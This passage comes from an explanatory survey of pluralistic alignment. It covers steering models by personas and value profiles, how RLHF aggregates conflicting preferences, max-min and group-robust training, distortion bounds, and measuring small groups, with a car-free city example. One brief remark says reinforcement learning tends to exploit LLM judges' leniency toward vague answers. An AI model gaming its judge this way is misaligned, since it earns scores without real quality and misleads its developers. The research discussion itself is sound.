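The search repeatedly tries changes, mostly keeps those that raise the score, and becomes stricter over time. The final answers then serve as examples in a chatbot's prompt, so the method involves no fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy using these examples was within one percentage point of accuracy using real survey answers on both GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA. To find out why, Mahbub and colleagues tested other sets of examples with just as many correct answers but less coherence, and accuracy fell by about eight points on both benchmarks.

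A coherent set of answers may be a coherent stereotype, because the method uses the base model's own predictions to judge which answers fit together. The method did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For these countries, the researchers found the answers where the model's confidence was lowest, replaced four of them with the survey's majority answers, and searched again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they picked the four questions at random. This is a large effect from four answers and a single random seed, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The method also needs a capable model. With OLMo-3-7B, the examples made results worse on three of four benchmarks.

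### Stating values instead of demographics

A description of a person's values can replace a demographic label. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use one language model, the encoder, to write a value profile in plain words from some of a person's past ratings. A second model, the decoder, learns to predict the person's other ratings from the profile alone. When asked whether refusing a vaccine is moral, the decoder gives "immoral" a 94% probability if the profile puts the collective good first, and gives "moral" 92% if it stresses individual liberty.

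To compare profiles with demographics, the researchers trained a decoder on each kind of description and measured

usable information = loss with no description − loss with the description

for people who were not in the training data. If the loss were 1.00 with no description, 0.80 with the person's actual ratings and 0.86 with a profile, the profile would preserve 0.14 / 0.20 = 70% of the information in the ratings. The real profiles preserved over 70% on all four large datasets. Demographics added little to predictions about hate speech or toxic chatbot answers, even when the description listed every recorded attribute. OpinionQA was the exception. There, demographics carried more information than profiles, because they included political affiliation.

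Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few clusters, with one shared profile per cluster. For toxicity, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information and differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerated. With four clusters, membership was spread almost evenly across all the demographic groups. On OpinionQA, by contrast, the clusters came close to separating liberals from conservatives, although the method was not given anyone's political leaning.

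A profile can show that someone cares about tradition without showing how much. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore steers models toward a list of values, each with a requested intensity, such as benevolence at +6 on a scale from −10 to 10. The model succeeds if its answer scores close to the requested intensity on every listed value.

Asking LLM judges to rate how strongly a text expresses a value does not give a reliable score. On 48% of texts, the judges disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Kim and colleagues instead have the judges compare texts, usually two at a time, and fit a score to each text with a model equivalent to Bradley-Terry when the comparisons are pairwise. They then score a new answer by ranking it against texts with known scores. This reduced the disagreement over direction to 29%, which is still high. The ten models did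 not respond symmetrically when steered to requested intensities, and when a prompt combined several values, a strong one tended to dominate. Value profiles improved predictions of some groups' survey answers. For religious groups in OpinionQA, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 44.5% to 57.4%.

### What each method needs for a new group

These studies use different questions, models and measures, so their scores can't be ranked against one another. Their requirements are easier to compare.

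| Method | Data | Main cost | A group not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | None | Almost none | Name it, then check against real answers |
| Tan and colleagues | Survey answers by subgroup | One LoRA correction | Works for new pairs of known attributes, on known questions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Individual answers with 11 attributes | Reinforcement learning | Enter the profile; modest gains in new countries |
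| *PLURAL* | About 100 survey respondents per country | Generating up to 20,500 triplets, and one correction per country | Needs new data and a new correction |
| *Modular Pluralism* | Texts from each community | A small model per community, run for every question | Needs a new community model |
| GPO | Answers from many groups | One small network | Needs 15 or 20 examples |
| Coherence maximization | Questions, and few or no answers | A search of four to six hours | Search again; unreliable for some countries |
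| Value profiles | Several ratings per person | One trained decoder | Infer a profile or let people write one |
| *VALUEFLOW* | Stated values, or texts to infer them from | A large database of ranked texts | State the values and intensities |

The best method for a city depends mainly on what it already has. If its survey covers the group and the topic, putting a few real answers in a strong model's prompt is the easiest thing to try after a plain persona prompt. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the city has thousands of answers, has to run a small model on its own computers, or finds that prompts overshoot. A community that can say what it wants, such as a disability organization, can write its own value profile without a survey.

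### Are demographic labels a fair input?

Tan and colleagues warn that training on a group's most common answer can treat group membership as if it determined what a person thinks. One Japanese evaluator for *PLURAL* wrote that society in Japan emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression and diversity. The more closely a model matched the country's typical values, the worse it would serve this person. Sorensen and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that it may be more justifiable to represent people by their values than by their birthplace or ethnicity, because people can reflect on their values and endorse or reject them, but do not choose where they are born or their ethnicity.

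One argument for labels is that the alternative, a value profile inferred from someone's ratings, is a guess about her beliefs, which she may consider more private than her age. The guess can also be wrong, because several sets of values could explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles. Labels also make it possible to see which groups are losing out. Without them, nobody would have noticed that fine-tuning helped older Malays in Singapore the least. Labels sometimes predict opinion well too, as on OpinionQA.

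That last argument is weaker than it looks. The attribute that made demographics so useful on OpinionQA was political affiliation, which people choose and which already summarizes many of their values, so it is more like a value profile than like age or ethnicity. Where the records had no such attribute, as with toxicity, demographics predicted little. Describing groups by their values instead of by labels also doesn't remove every danger, since a model that can speak convincingly for a group can still produce propaganda aimed at it or fake grassroots support within it.

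Whether a model should use a group label depends largely on who supplies the label and why. A researcher who wants to know how Malays over 55 answered a survey has to name them. A resident who asks how her Muslim neighbors might see a car-free plan has chosen the perspective herself and can judge the answer as one view among several. A system that guesses her religion from her name and changes its advice without telling her is much harder to defend, because she can't correct a label she doesn't know about.

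## Training one model when people disagree

Most people who use a chatbot don't tell it which group they belong to or what they value. A resident who asks only whether the city should close its center to cars gets the model's default answer, as does everyone else who asks. That default could be designed to please people on average, to protect the people it serves worst, to vary as opinion varies, or to cover every view at once. Developers choose among these when they pick a training objective, often without realizing it.

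### What pooled comparisons reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users, but students who need the grant may never hear of it.

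A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose two answers have the following values to two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

B is worth almost twice as much as A on average. But the reward model is trained only on choices, and each person chooses A with probability σ(s × (value of A − value of B)), where the scale s measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At s = 30, group 1 picks A 95% of the time and group 2 almost never does, so A wins 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of comparisons. At s = 10, group 1 picks A only 73% of the time, and A's share falls to 44%. A wins most comparisons only when s is above about 16.

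Noise helps here because it shows how much people care. When people almost always pick the option they prefer, group 1's slight preference counts as much as group 2's strong one. When choices are noisier, people who barely prefer A often pick B by accident, while people who strongly prefer B still rarely pick A. More careful annotators would therefore make the trained model worse on average. RLHF then exaggerates the result. With a drift penalty of 0.1 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, A's 57% share of the choices becomes about 95% of the output.

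With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the same set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If P(y over z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, then at the lowest loss every answer y satisfies

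average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z = average of P(y over z) over all z

The right side is the Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher reward.

Suppose the city's chatbot can recommend closing the center fully, closing it with exemptions, or changing nothing, and 55% of residents rank the options in that order. The other 45% rank closure with exemptions first, no change second and full closure last.

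| | Beats full closure | Beats exemptions | Beats no change | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Exemptions | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| No change | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

Exemptions get the highest reward, although a majority prefers full closure. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favors the compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. The classic criticism is that it also favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

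A compromise may be a good default for a city, but the result is fragile. Each of these changes would make full closure win:

- The collector leaves out "no change", which nobody ranks first.
- The developer replaces each split with the majority's choice before training, which Halpern and colleagues say is common. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Full closure wins two and exemptions one.
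- The candidates include nine paraphrases of the exemptions answer. They split the vote when compared with one another, which pulls their Borda count down to 54.5%.
- Supporters of full closure pretend that exemptions are their last choice.

The paraphrases are the most likely problem in practice, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone still has to decide what counts as close. Dishonest ranking seems less worrying, and Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider it less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring rule instead of a single winner.

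They also point out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model must score answers that nobody has judged. The Borda proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models use the same weights to score all answers, and Halpern and colleagues describe simple cases in which every annotator prefers one answer to another but such a model ranks it lower. Borda is therefore an idealized description of the goal of RLHF.

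### Detecting hidden disagreement

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and the range should be wide when people disagree about the answer. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If a person chose A over B, then

loss = −ln Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)) )

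Here Φ(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below u. Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's. If both variances are 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of people will choose A. If both are 8, it predicts 60%. The model can therefore represent disagreement without giving the two answers nearly equal means.

To summarize a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

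where a lower value indicates more hidden context. They tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For models trained on one kind of judgment, r² was 0.89 and 0.77. When they mixed the two kinds without labels, it fell to 0.53, so the method detected the conflict without anyone pointing it out.

The ranges can also make a model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but only 13% of the time when they compared the bottom 1% of each answer's range. Accuracy at recognizing helpful answers was 66%, compared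 with 68% for the standard model.

The same caution could backfire on questions of value. Any clear recommendation about the car-free center will get some very low scores, so a model trained to avoid them would probably learn to give vague answers. A wide range of scores is more useful as a warning that a question needs different treatment.

It is also only a warning, because the ranges don't show who disagrees and may not match people's real values. The method treats the scores of two answers as independent. In the example above, the people who value A at 0.6 are the same people who value B at 0.5. If the two scores were drawn independently, A would beat B only 36% of the time, but 60% of people prefer A.

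Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can always identify which answer has the higher average value. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is deeply divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person are enough under some assumptions, and that the time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel. Slider ratings like PRISM's are another measure of preference strength.

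### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows the groups, or can infer them, can train for whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take this idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member. The model maximizes

lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(π, π₀)

where the second term is the usual drift penalty. Training has two stages.

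1. To find the groups, the developer starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. Each reward model is then retrained on its own annotators, and the process repeats until the assignments settle.
2. At each step of reinforcement learning, the developer calculates every group's average reward and updates the language model to please the group with the lowest.

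In a small test, 80% of the preference data favored positive movie reviews and 20% favored short ones. Ordinary RLHF made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, the reviews were both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, in varying ratios. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered 2 to 1, accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance, and at 10 to 1 it fell to 42%. Accuracy for the other group rose from 67% to 72%.

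They then trained language models on three such pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The results are averages over the three pairs.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| One reward, A outnumbers B 2 to 1 | 56% | 48% |
| One reward, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
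| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

Group A apparently loses nothing when training protects group B. That is encouraging, but the test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. It may also have been an easy case, since a review can be both positive and short. When preferences conflict, such as over whether a city center should be open to cars, protecting one group has to leave another worse off.

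Another difficulty is that the objective compares rewards across groups. Adding 5 to every score in group B's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but group B might no longer count as the worst off. A developer using the method has to decide when two groups are equally satisfied, and can't determine this from the preference comparisons.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid comparing rewards by comparing losses. Their method shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimization but is unrelated to it. It minimizes the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss:

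minimize the largest of L(1), L(2), ..., L(K)

where L(g) is the average DPO loss on group g's preference pairs. In practice, each group has a weight, and training alternates between two updates. One multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The other trains the model on the weighted losses. A further correction stops groups with little data from falling behind.

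Suppose two equally large groups each start with a weight of 0.5, and their losses are 0.9 and 0.5. With η = 1, one round changes the weights to 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same for five rounds, the first group's weight would reach 0.88. *MPO* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF also amounts to a weighted mixture, with the least favorable weights.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss version of the method on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They used GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most common answer as the preferred one. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method lowered the loss for the country where it was highest and narrowed the gap between countries. The weights rose for the two countries on which the model was least accurate at the start. Training on the most common answer still leaves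 out minority views within each country.

With this method, the prompt names the group, so the model can answer each group differently instead of giving everyone the same default. The method ensures that the model learns every group's preferences reasonably well, which makes it more suitable for steerable pluralism. A group's loss can also stay high even when the model has learned its preferences well. If a group is split 50/50 on every question, its average loss can never fall below ln 2 = 0.69, while a group split 90/10 can reach 0.33. Training would keep adding weight to the evenly split group even after the model had learned all it could about that group.

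### When a tiny group decides

The usual objection to both methods is that a very small group can determine the outcome. Suppose answer A is worth 1.0 to 99% of people and 0.4 to the other 1%, while answer B is worth 0.5 to the 99% and 0.45 to the 1%.

| | 99% of people | 1% of people | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.994 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4995 | 0.45 |

The max-min rule picks B. Nearly everyone loses half the value so that one person in a hundred can gain 0.05. The result would be the same if the small group were one person in a million, because the rule ignores group size. The result therefore depends heavily on how people are divided into groups, and an algorithm that finds groups in noisy data could let a handful of careless annotators control the default.

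Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative and suggest a setting that balances the worst case against the average. A more transparent compromise is to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when each person's values are a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Max-min is the special case in which the guaranteed minimum is as high as possible.

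In the example, a minimum of 0.45 still forces the model to give B every time, and a minimum of 0.4 lets it give A every time. A minimum of 0.42 lets it give A 60% of the time, which raises the average to about 0.80. People can argue about whether 0.42 is acceptable, a question that the max-min rule obscures.

There is a good argument for max-min when a bad answer does serious harm. In the college example, a sentence about the Pell Grant takes most students a few seconds to read, but leaving it out could keep someone from getting a degree. The rule works badly when it helps the worst-off group only a little and makes everyone else much worse off.

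### How much average value training can lose

Even a developer who cares only about the average can't be sure that RLHF will deliver it, as the example with A and B showed. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. For one population,

distortion = best achievable average value / average value of the trained model

A method's overall distortion is its highest distortion across all populations whose values lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the opening example at s = 30, a model that always gives A has a distortion of 0.70 / 0.36 = 1.9.

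If each person makes one comparison, every method that learns from comparisons has a distortion of at least about s/2 for some population. An example with s = 10 shows where s/2 comes from. Suppose B is worth 1 to 1% of people and nothing to the rest, while A is worth 0.0021 to the other 99% and nothing to the 1%. The 99% barely care, so they choose A only slightly more than half the time, but this is enough for A to win 50.02% of all comparisons. B's average value is 0.01 and A's is 0.0021, so choosing the winner gives a distortion of 4.8, close to s/2 = 5.

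Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which has no reward model. It treats training as a game between two models, each trying to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The trained model π is the one that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

where P(π over π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. If people's preferences form a cycle, this produces a mixture. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whatever single answer a model always gave, an opponent could beat it, so the best strategy is to give each one a third of the time.

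These are the guarantees when s is large. The drift limit keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

| | Distortion without a drift limit | Distortion with a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best any method can guarantee | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and a multiple of s² | Can grow exponentially with s, or without any bound |

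Nash learning is therefore as good as possible by this measure, but it is not a way to represent minorities. If one answer beats every other, Nash learning without a drift limit gives that answer every time, even if it wins each contest by 51 to 49. In the example with three policies for the city center, it would always recommend full closure, while RLHF would favor the exemptions. Nash learning's better guarantee concerns the worst possible population, so it doesn't show that full closure is the better default for this city.

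The bottom right cell of the table looks alarming for nearly every chatbot, but a 2026 reply suggests that it describes an avoidable problem. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, who include Haghtalab, blame a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model tends to give. They analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme scores, and find that in a representative case its distortion grows roughly as

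s × B

where B is the largest log ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and in the starting model. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is ln 20, or about 3. With no mismatch, distortion grows in proportion to s, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

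I find this reply largely convincing because it explains the earlier result instead of contradicting it. It also suggests that developers should collect comparisons between answers the starting model would actually give. That advice conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' case for deliberately varied candidate responses. A varied set departs from the model's usual output and makes the answers in a pair depend on each other, and Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can be unbounded under such dependent sampling. These are worst cases, and Zhang and colleagues' measured gains are real, so I would still collect the varied answers. A developer could reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the starting model to produce that variety.

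Distortion also concerns only the average, so it doesn't show who bears the loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines this question for groups. Knowing which type of user gave each judgment should help, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that with feedback from every type, training can learn the best single model. However, no DPO-style loss can do this reliably while using the data efficiently.

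### Several rewards instead of one

The objectives so far all choose one compromise or one winner. A developer who wants answers to vary as opinion does can train several reward models and let them disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) calls a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers,

share of reward functions that score A above B = share of people who prefer A to B

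If 60% of residents prefer the answer in favor of closing the city center, three of five equally weighted reward functions should score that answer higher. Each reward function is used to train a separate version of the model, so a user gets answers with a consistent outlook rather than support for closure in one sentence and opposition in the next. The method doesn't need group labels or annotators' identities.

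The set of reward functions can be small. The paper proves that a number proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average calibration error of ε, so halving the error at most doubles the number needed. The set can also leave out extreme outliers and remain nearly calibrated. With LoRA, storing a version of the model for each reward function would take little space.

However, a set of outlooks that is calibrated on every pair could still combine opinions in ways that few residents do. Suppose 60% of residents want to close the center and 60% want higher parking fees. These could be the same people, or as few as 20% of residents could want both. The shares on each question are the same either way. Recording who made each comparison would help rule out unrealistic combinations.

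Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such a set. A product can show several answers side by side, choose the one that best matches a user's stated preference, or combine them into a single text. It can also pick one at random each time, which gives distributional pluralism.

### Training for an answer that people share

One kind of combined text is a consensus statement that people with different opinions can accept. Halpern and colleagues trace this approach to a 2022 paper by Michiel Bakker and others, who fine-tuned language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. This approach changes what the model writes, while the methods above mainly change which existing answer is chosen.

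A system that writes such statements still needs a rule for choosing among drafts. Suppose it predicts how much each of three residents would approve of each of two drafts.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Draft 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Draft 1 has the highest average approval but leaves out resident 3, while draft 2 has the highest minimum approval. This is the same dispute between averages and minimums as before, except that the system can also write a third draft, perhaps one that keeps the closure and adds a delivery window for resident 3's shop. Consensus training makes most sense when new wording or a new proposal can satisfy more people than any existing answer.

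A consensus statement works well for a group that has to decide something together. It is less useful to a resident making up her own mind. She needs an overview of the disagreement, and a statement that everyone accepts tends to omit whatever they still disagree about.

### Training for an overview

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to give this kind of overview without being asked. Its method, OP-GRPO, rewards a model for covering a range of human perspectives in one answer. The trained models did better than larger models that were only instructed to be pluralistic, and better than *Modular Pluralism*, which consults several community models. Qwen3-8B had the highest overall score among the trained models, and smaller ones were competitive with larger models without this training. Performance also held up as the models had to cover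 more perspectives.

The trained models' answers were shorter than those of the untrained models, which tended to write much more without a length limit, so the higher scores did not come from length. The paper suggests that the trained models learned the pattern of a pluralistic answer.

The evidence comes from an LLM judge and the paper's own benchmark. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit such judges' leniency toward vague answers. The result would be more persuasive if people who hold the views also felt represented, which is what OvertonBench measures. Still, training a small model for coverage seems to work better than prompting a large one, which is useful to a city with a limited budget.

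### Matching the objective to the aim

The choice depends on what the default answer is for and on what the developer knows about the people who gave feedback.

| Aim | Objective | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average satisfaction | Nash learning, or RLHF with candidates close to the starting model's own answers | Pooled comparisons | Weak majority preferences outweigh strong minority ones |
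| No group served very badly | MaxMin-RLHF, or the highest average with a guaranteed minimum | Groups, and a way to compare their satisfaction | A tiny group decides for everyone |
| Equal quality when users name their group | Group Robust Preference Optimization | Comparisons labeled by group | Extra weight goes to groups that are divided internally |
| Answers that vary as opinion does | Pairwise calibrated rewards | Pooled comparisons, and a model for each reward | One user sees one view |
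| A text that a group can adopt | Consensus training | Opinions from the group's members | Remaining disagreements disappear |
| Advice for someone undecided | Overton reinforcement learning | A range of perspectives for each question | The answer satisfies the judge but not the people |

A public chatbot probably needs more than one of these approaches. Average satisfaction is a sensible target for making the city's chatbot explain parking permits clearly, but an overview of people's views is better when someone asks whether to close the center to cars. Distributional preference learning could help sort the questions, since a wide range of scores suggests that people disagree. But it can't distinguish a conflict of values from confusion about a factual question, so someone would still have to read the flagged questions before deciding which ones need an overview.

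## Representing small groups

Max-min training protects whichever group a model serves worst, so it requires measuring how well the model serves each group. This is difficult for small groups, because surveys reach few of their members and even a large error for them barely changes an overall score. Weaker results for small communities on CommunityBench suggest that models may also have learned less about them.

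### Sampling error

Suppose a share p of a group holds some view. In a random sample of n members, the measured share will usually differ a little from p. About 95% of samples fall within this margin:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If 10% of a group holds a view, the margin of error on that figure is 1.9 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 people and 9.3 points with a sample of 40. The smaller sample can barely distinguish a view that one member in ten holds from one that almost nobody holds. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

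The number of respondents in a group falls quickly as traits are combined. Suppose a city surveys 1,000 residents, of whom a fifth are 65 or over, half are women and 5% belong to a minority religion. If these traits are unrelated, the sample would include about five women aged 65 or over who belong to that religion.

| Group | People in the sample | Margin for a 10% view |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
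| Aged 65 or over | 200 | 4.2 points |
| Women aged 65 or over | 100 | 5.9 points |
| Women aged 65 or over in the minority religion | 5 | Too few for the formula |

There is a 59% chance that none of the five women in the last row holds the view. The city would have to survey 8,000 residents to reach 40 women like them.

Sampling error can also make a model look worse than it is. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, randomly split groups of real Pew respondents in half and compared the two halves' answers. The average total variation distance was 0.079 for groups sharing one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. Even a perfect model would therefore seem to do worse on narrower groups. In one test, the simulated answers of Republican atheists differed from the real ones by 0.277, which looked unusually bad. After the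 researchers subtracted 0.099 for sampling noise, the error was smaller than for a typical group.

Collecting more answers from the same people doesn't make up for having too few people from a group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 101,286 safety ratings that 252 people gave to chatbot conversations. Only ten of the raters were Indigenous. The paper reports that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but ten people are too few to establish that, even if each rated hundreds of conversations.

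Small samples can still reveal large differences. In one conversation, a chatbot cheerfully went along with a user's suggestion to look for "the lynching tree". Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. The margin of error on that 34-point difference is about 27 points, so the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 61 points.

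### Partial pooling

Statisticians often improve estimates for small groups by borrowing strength from similar ones, which they call partial pooling. In a simple version,

estimate = (y + κm) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of sampled members, y is the number of them who hold the view, m is the average share who hold it in similar groups, and κ is the number of respondents that this average counts for. Statisticians can estimate κ from the data, and it is smaller when the groups differ more from one another.

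Suppose three of the five older women in the minority religion want the car-free center to stay open to cars during worship. The average in similar groups is 20%, and κ is 20. The estimate is (3 + 20 × 0.2) / 25 = 28%, far below the 60% in the sample. If 60 of 100 such women had wanted this, the estimate would be (60 + 20 × 0.2) / 120 = 53%.

Partial pooling assumes that a group resembles the others unless its own members provide enough evidence otherwise. If the five women were an unusual sample, 28% is probably closer to the truth than 60%. But they may really differ from everyone else, perhaps because their place of worship is in the center. In that case partial pooling hides the difference, especially for the smallest groups.

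Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested a version of partial pooling that also uses patterns by age and sex. The data came from a Korean survey about services such as YouTube and messaging apps. Kim divided its 8,675 respondents into 14 groups by sex and age. With 100 respondents, partial pooling was as accurate on average as simple group percentages were with about 384 respondents.

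Its uncertainty estimates were less reliable. Its 95% intervals contained the true share only 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but probably did not remove the bias from pooling. With 100 respondents, the intervals contained the true share only 68% of the time for the groups and services where usage was closest to 0% or 100%, and a rare view's share would also be close to 0%. With 800 respondents, the average error was 3 points, but the worst group's error was 19.5.

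### How a good score hides a lost view

Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers, while a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, which suggests a close match, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that gave the answers 80%, 10% and 10% of the time would also score 0.1, even though it would give all three.

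The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the people's answers to the model's becomes infinite when the model never gives an answer that someone chose, so it reveals the omission. However, one careless respondent can make it infinite. It is more practical to list the answers that at least, say, 5% of the group chose and show how often the model gives each one.

Some answers do disappear when language models simulate survey respondents. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had five models simulate up to 500 respondents each on three surveys that allowed several answers per question. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and answer option, no simulated respondent chose the option. Two of the models produced no respondents who had visited an emergency room, although 22% of the real Americans surveyed had. This is probably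 because most people don't visit one in a given year, so "no" is the best guess for nearly every individual. Doudkin, who works at Minds AI Labs, points out that losing a rare answer barely changes the average error.

When the models instead stated a probability for each option, none of the 128 came out at zero, but this result is almost guaranteed because any positive number counts.

### Averages and the worst-served group

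Suppose a city divides its residents into three groups and measures how far a model's answers are from each group's.

| Group | Share of residents | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.05 |
| B | 8% | 0.10 |
| C | 2% | 0.40 |

Weighting the distances by the number of people gives 0.06. Weighting the groups equally gives 0.18, and the worst group's distance is 0.40. Wu and Bodhwani argue that the choice should follow from the claim:

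- The average over people supports the claim that the model is close to the group of a typical resident. It says almost nothing about group C.
- The average over groups supports a claim about the typical group, but it depends on how the city draws the groups. If the city split A into nine equal groups with the same distance, the average would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, although the model had not changed.
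- The worst group's score supports the claim that no tested group fares worse. This is the most relevant figure for a minority, and the hardest to measure.

How well a model represents the worst-served group is hard to measure because a group may have the worst score only by chance in who was sampled. Suppose exactly 10% of every group holds a view, and the model gets this right for all of them. If a survey samples 17 people from each of 60 groups, there is a 74% chance that in at least one group, five or more of those sampled hold the view. The model would then seem wrong by at least 19 points for that group. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how models treat people with different pairs of traits, therefore sets its threshold so that the chance of any false finding in the whole search is 5%. A city should publish the worst group's sample size and margin of error with its score, and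 survey that group again before acting on the result.

### Flattening and exaggeration

A model can make groups too similar or too different. To measure both errors, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compare each country's answers with the average of all the countries. Cultural divergence, or CD, is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance defined earlier) between the two. Then

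Cultural Divergence Preservation = CD of the model's answers / CD of people's answers

A result below 100% means the model flattens the differences between countries, and one above 100% means it exaggerates them. Here is the result for two countries and a question with two options:

| | Country 1 choosing A | Country 2 choosing A | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Model that flattens | 55% | 45% | 25% |
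| Model that exaggerates | 70% | 30% | 415% |
| Model that swaps the countries | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Halving the difference reduces the score to a quarter, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. The last row shows the score's main weakness, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge. The score measures only the size of the differences, so a model that gets them backward can score a perfect 100%.

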